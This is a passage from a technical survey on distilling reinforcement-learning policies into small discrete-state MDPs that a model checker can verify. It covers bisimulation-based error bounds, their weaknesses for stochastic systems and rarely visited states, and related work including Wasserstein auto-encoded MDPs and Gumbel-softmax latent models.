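Instead of clustering afterwards, one can train a model with few enough discrete latent states for a checker. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* trains an encoder, a finite MDP and a simplified policy together, using losses that approximate violations of bisimulation. Let $L_P$ be the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions of the next latent state, averaged over the situations the policy visits. For discounted reachability, the values in the environment and the finite MDP then differ on average by at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.099 if $L_P = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. This bound is probably approximately correct, meaning that with enough recorded steps, one can estimate it to a chosen accuracy and confidence. However, the paper estimates an upper limit on $L_P$, which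 is the average probability that the model assigns to latent states other than the one that occurred. For a fair coin toss, this is 0.5 even if the model is perfect, so the estimated bound is useful only for nearly deterministic systems. Because it is an average, it can also miss large errors in rarely visited states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, include the terms of the bound directly in the training objective, which made training up to ten times faster. Hudák and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax method, which makes discrete variables trainable by gradient descent, for both the latent state and the memory. Policies that Storm computed on their model were competitive with standard reinforcement learning at balancing a pole on a cart. But training was unstable, the encoder sometimes used only a few of the available states, and they have not yet provided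 the error guarantees they plan.
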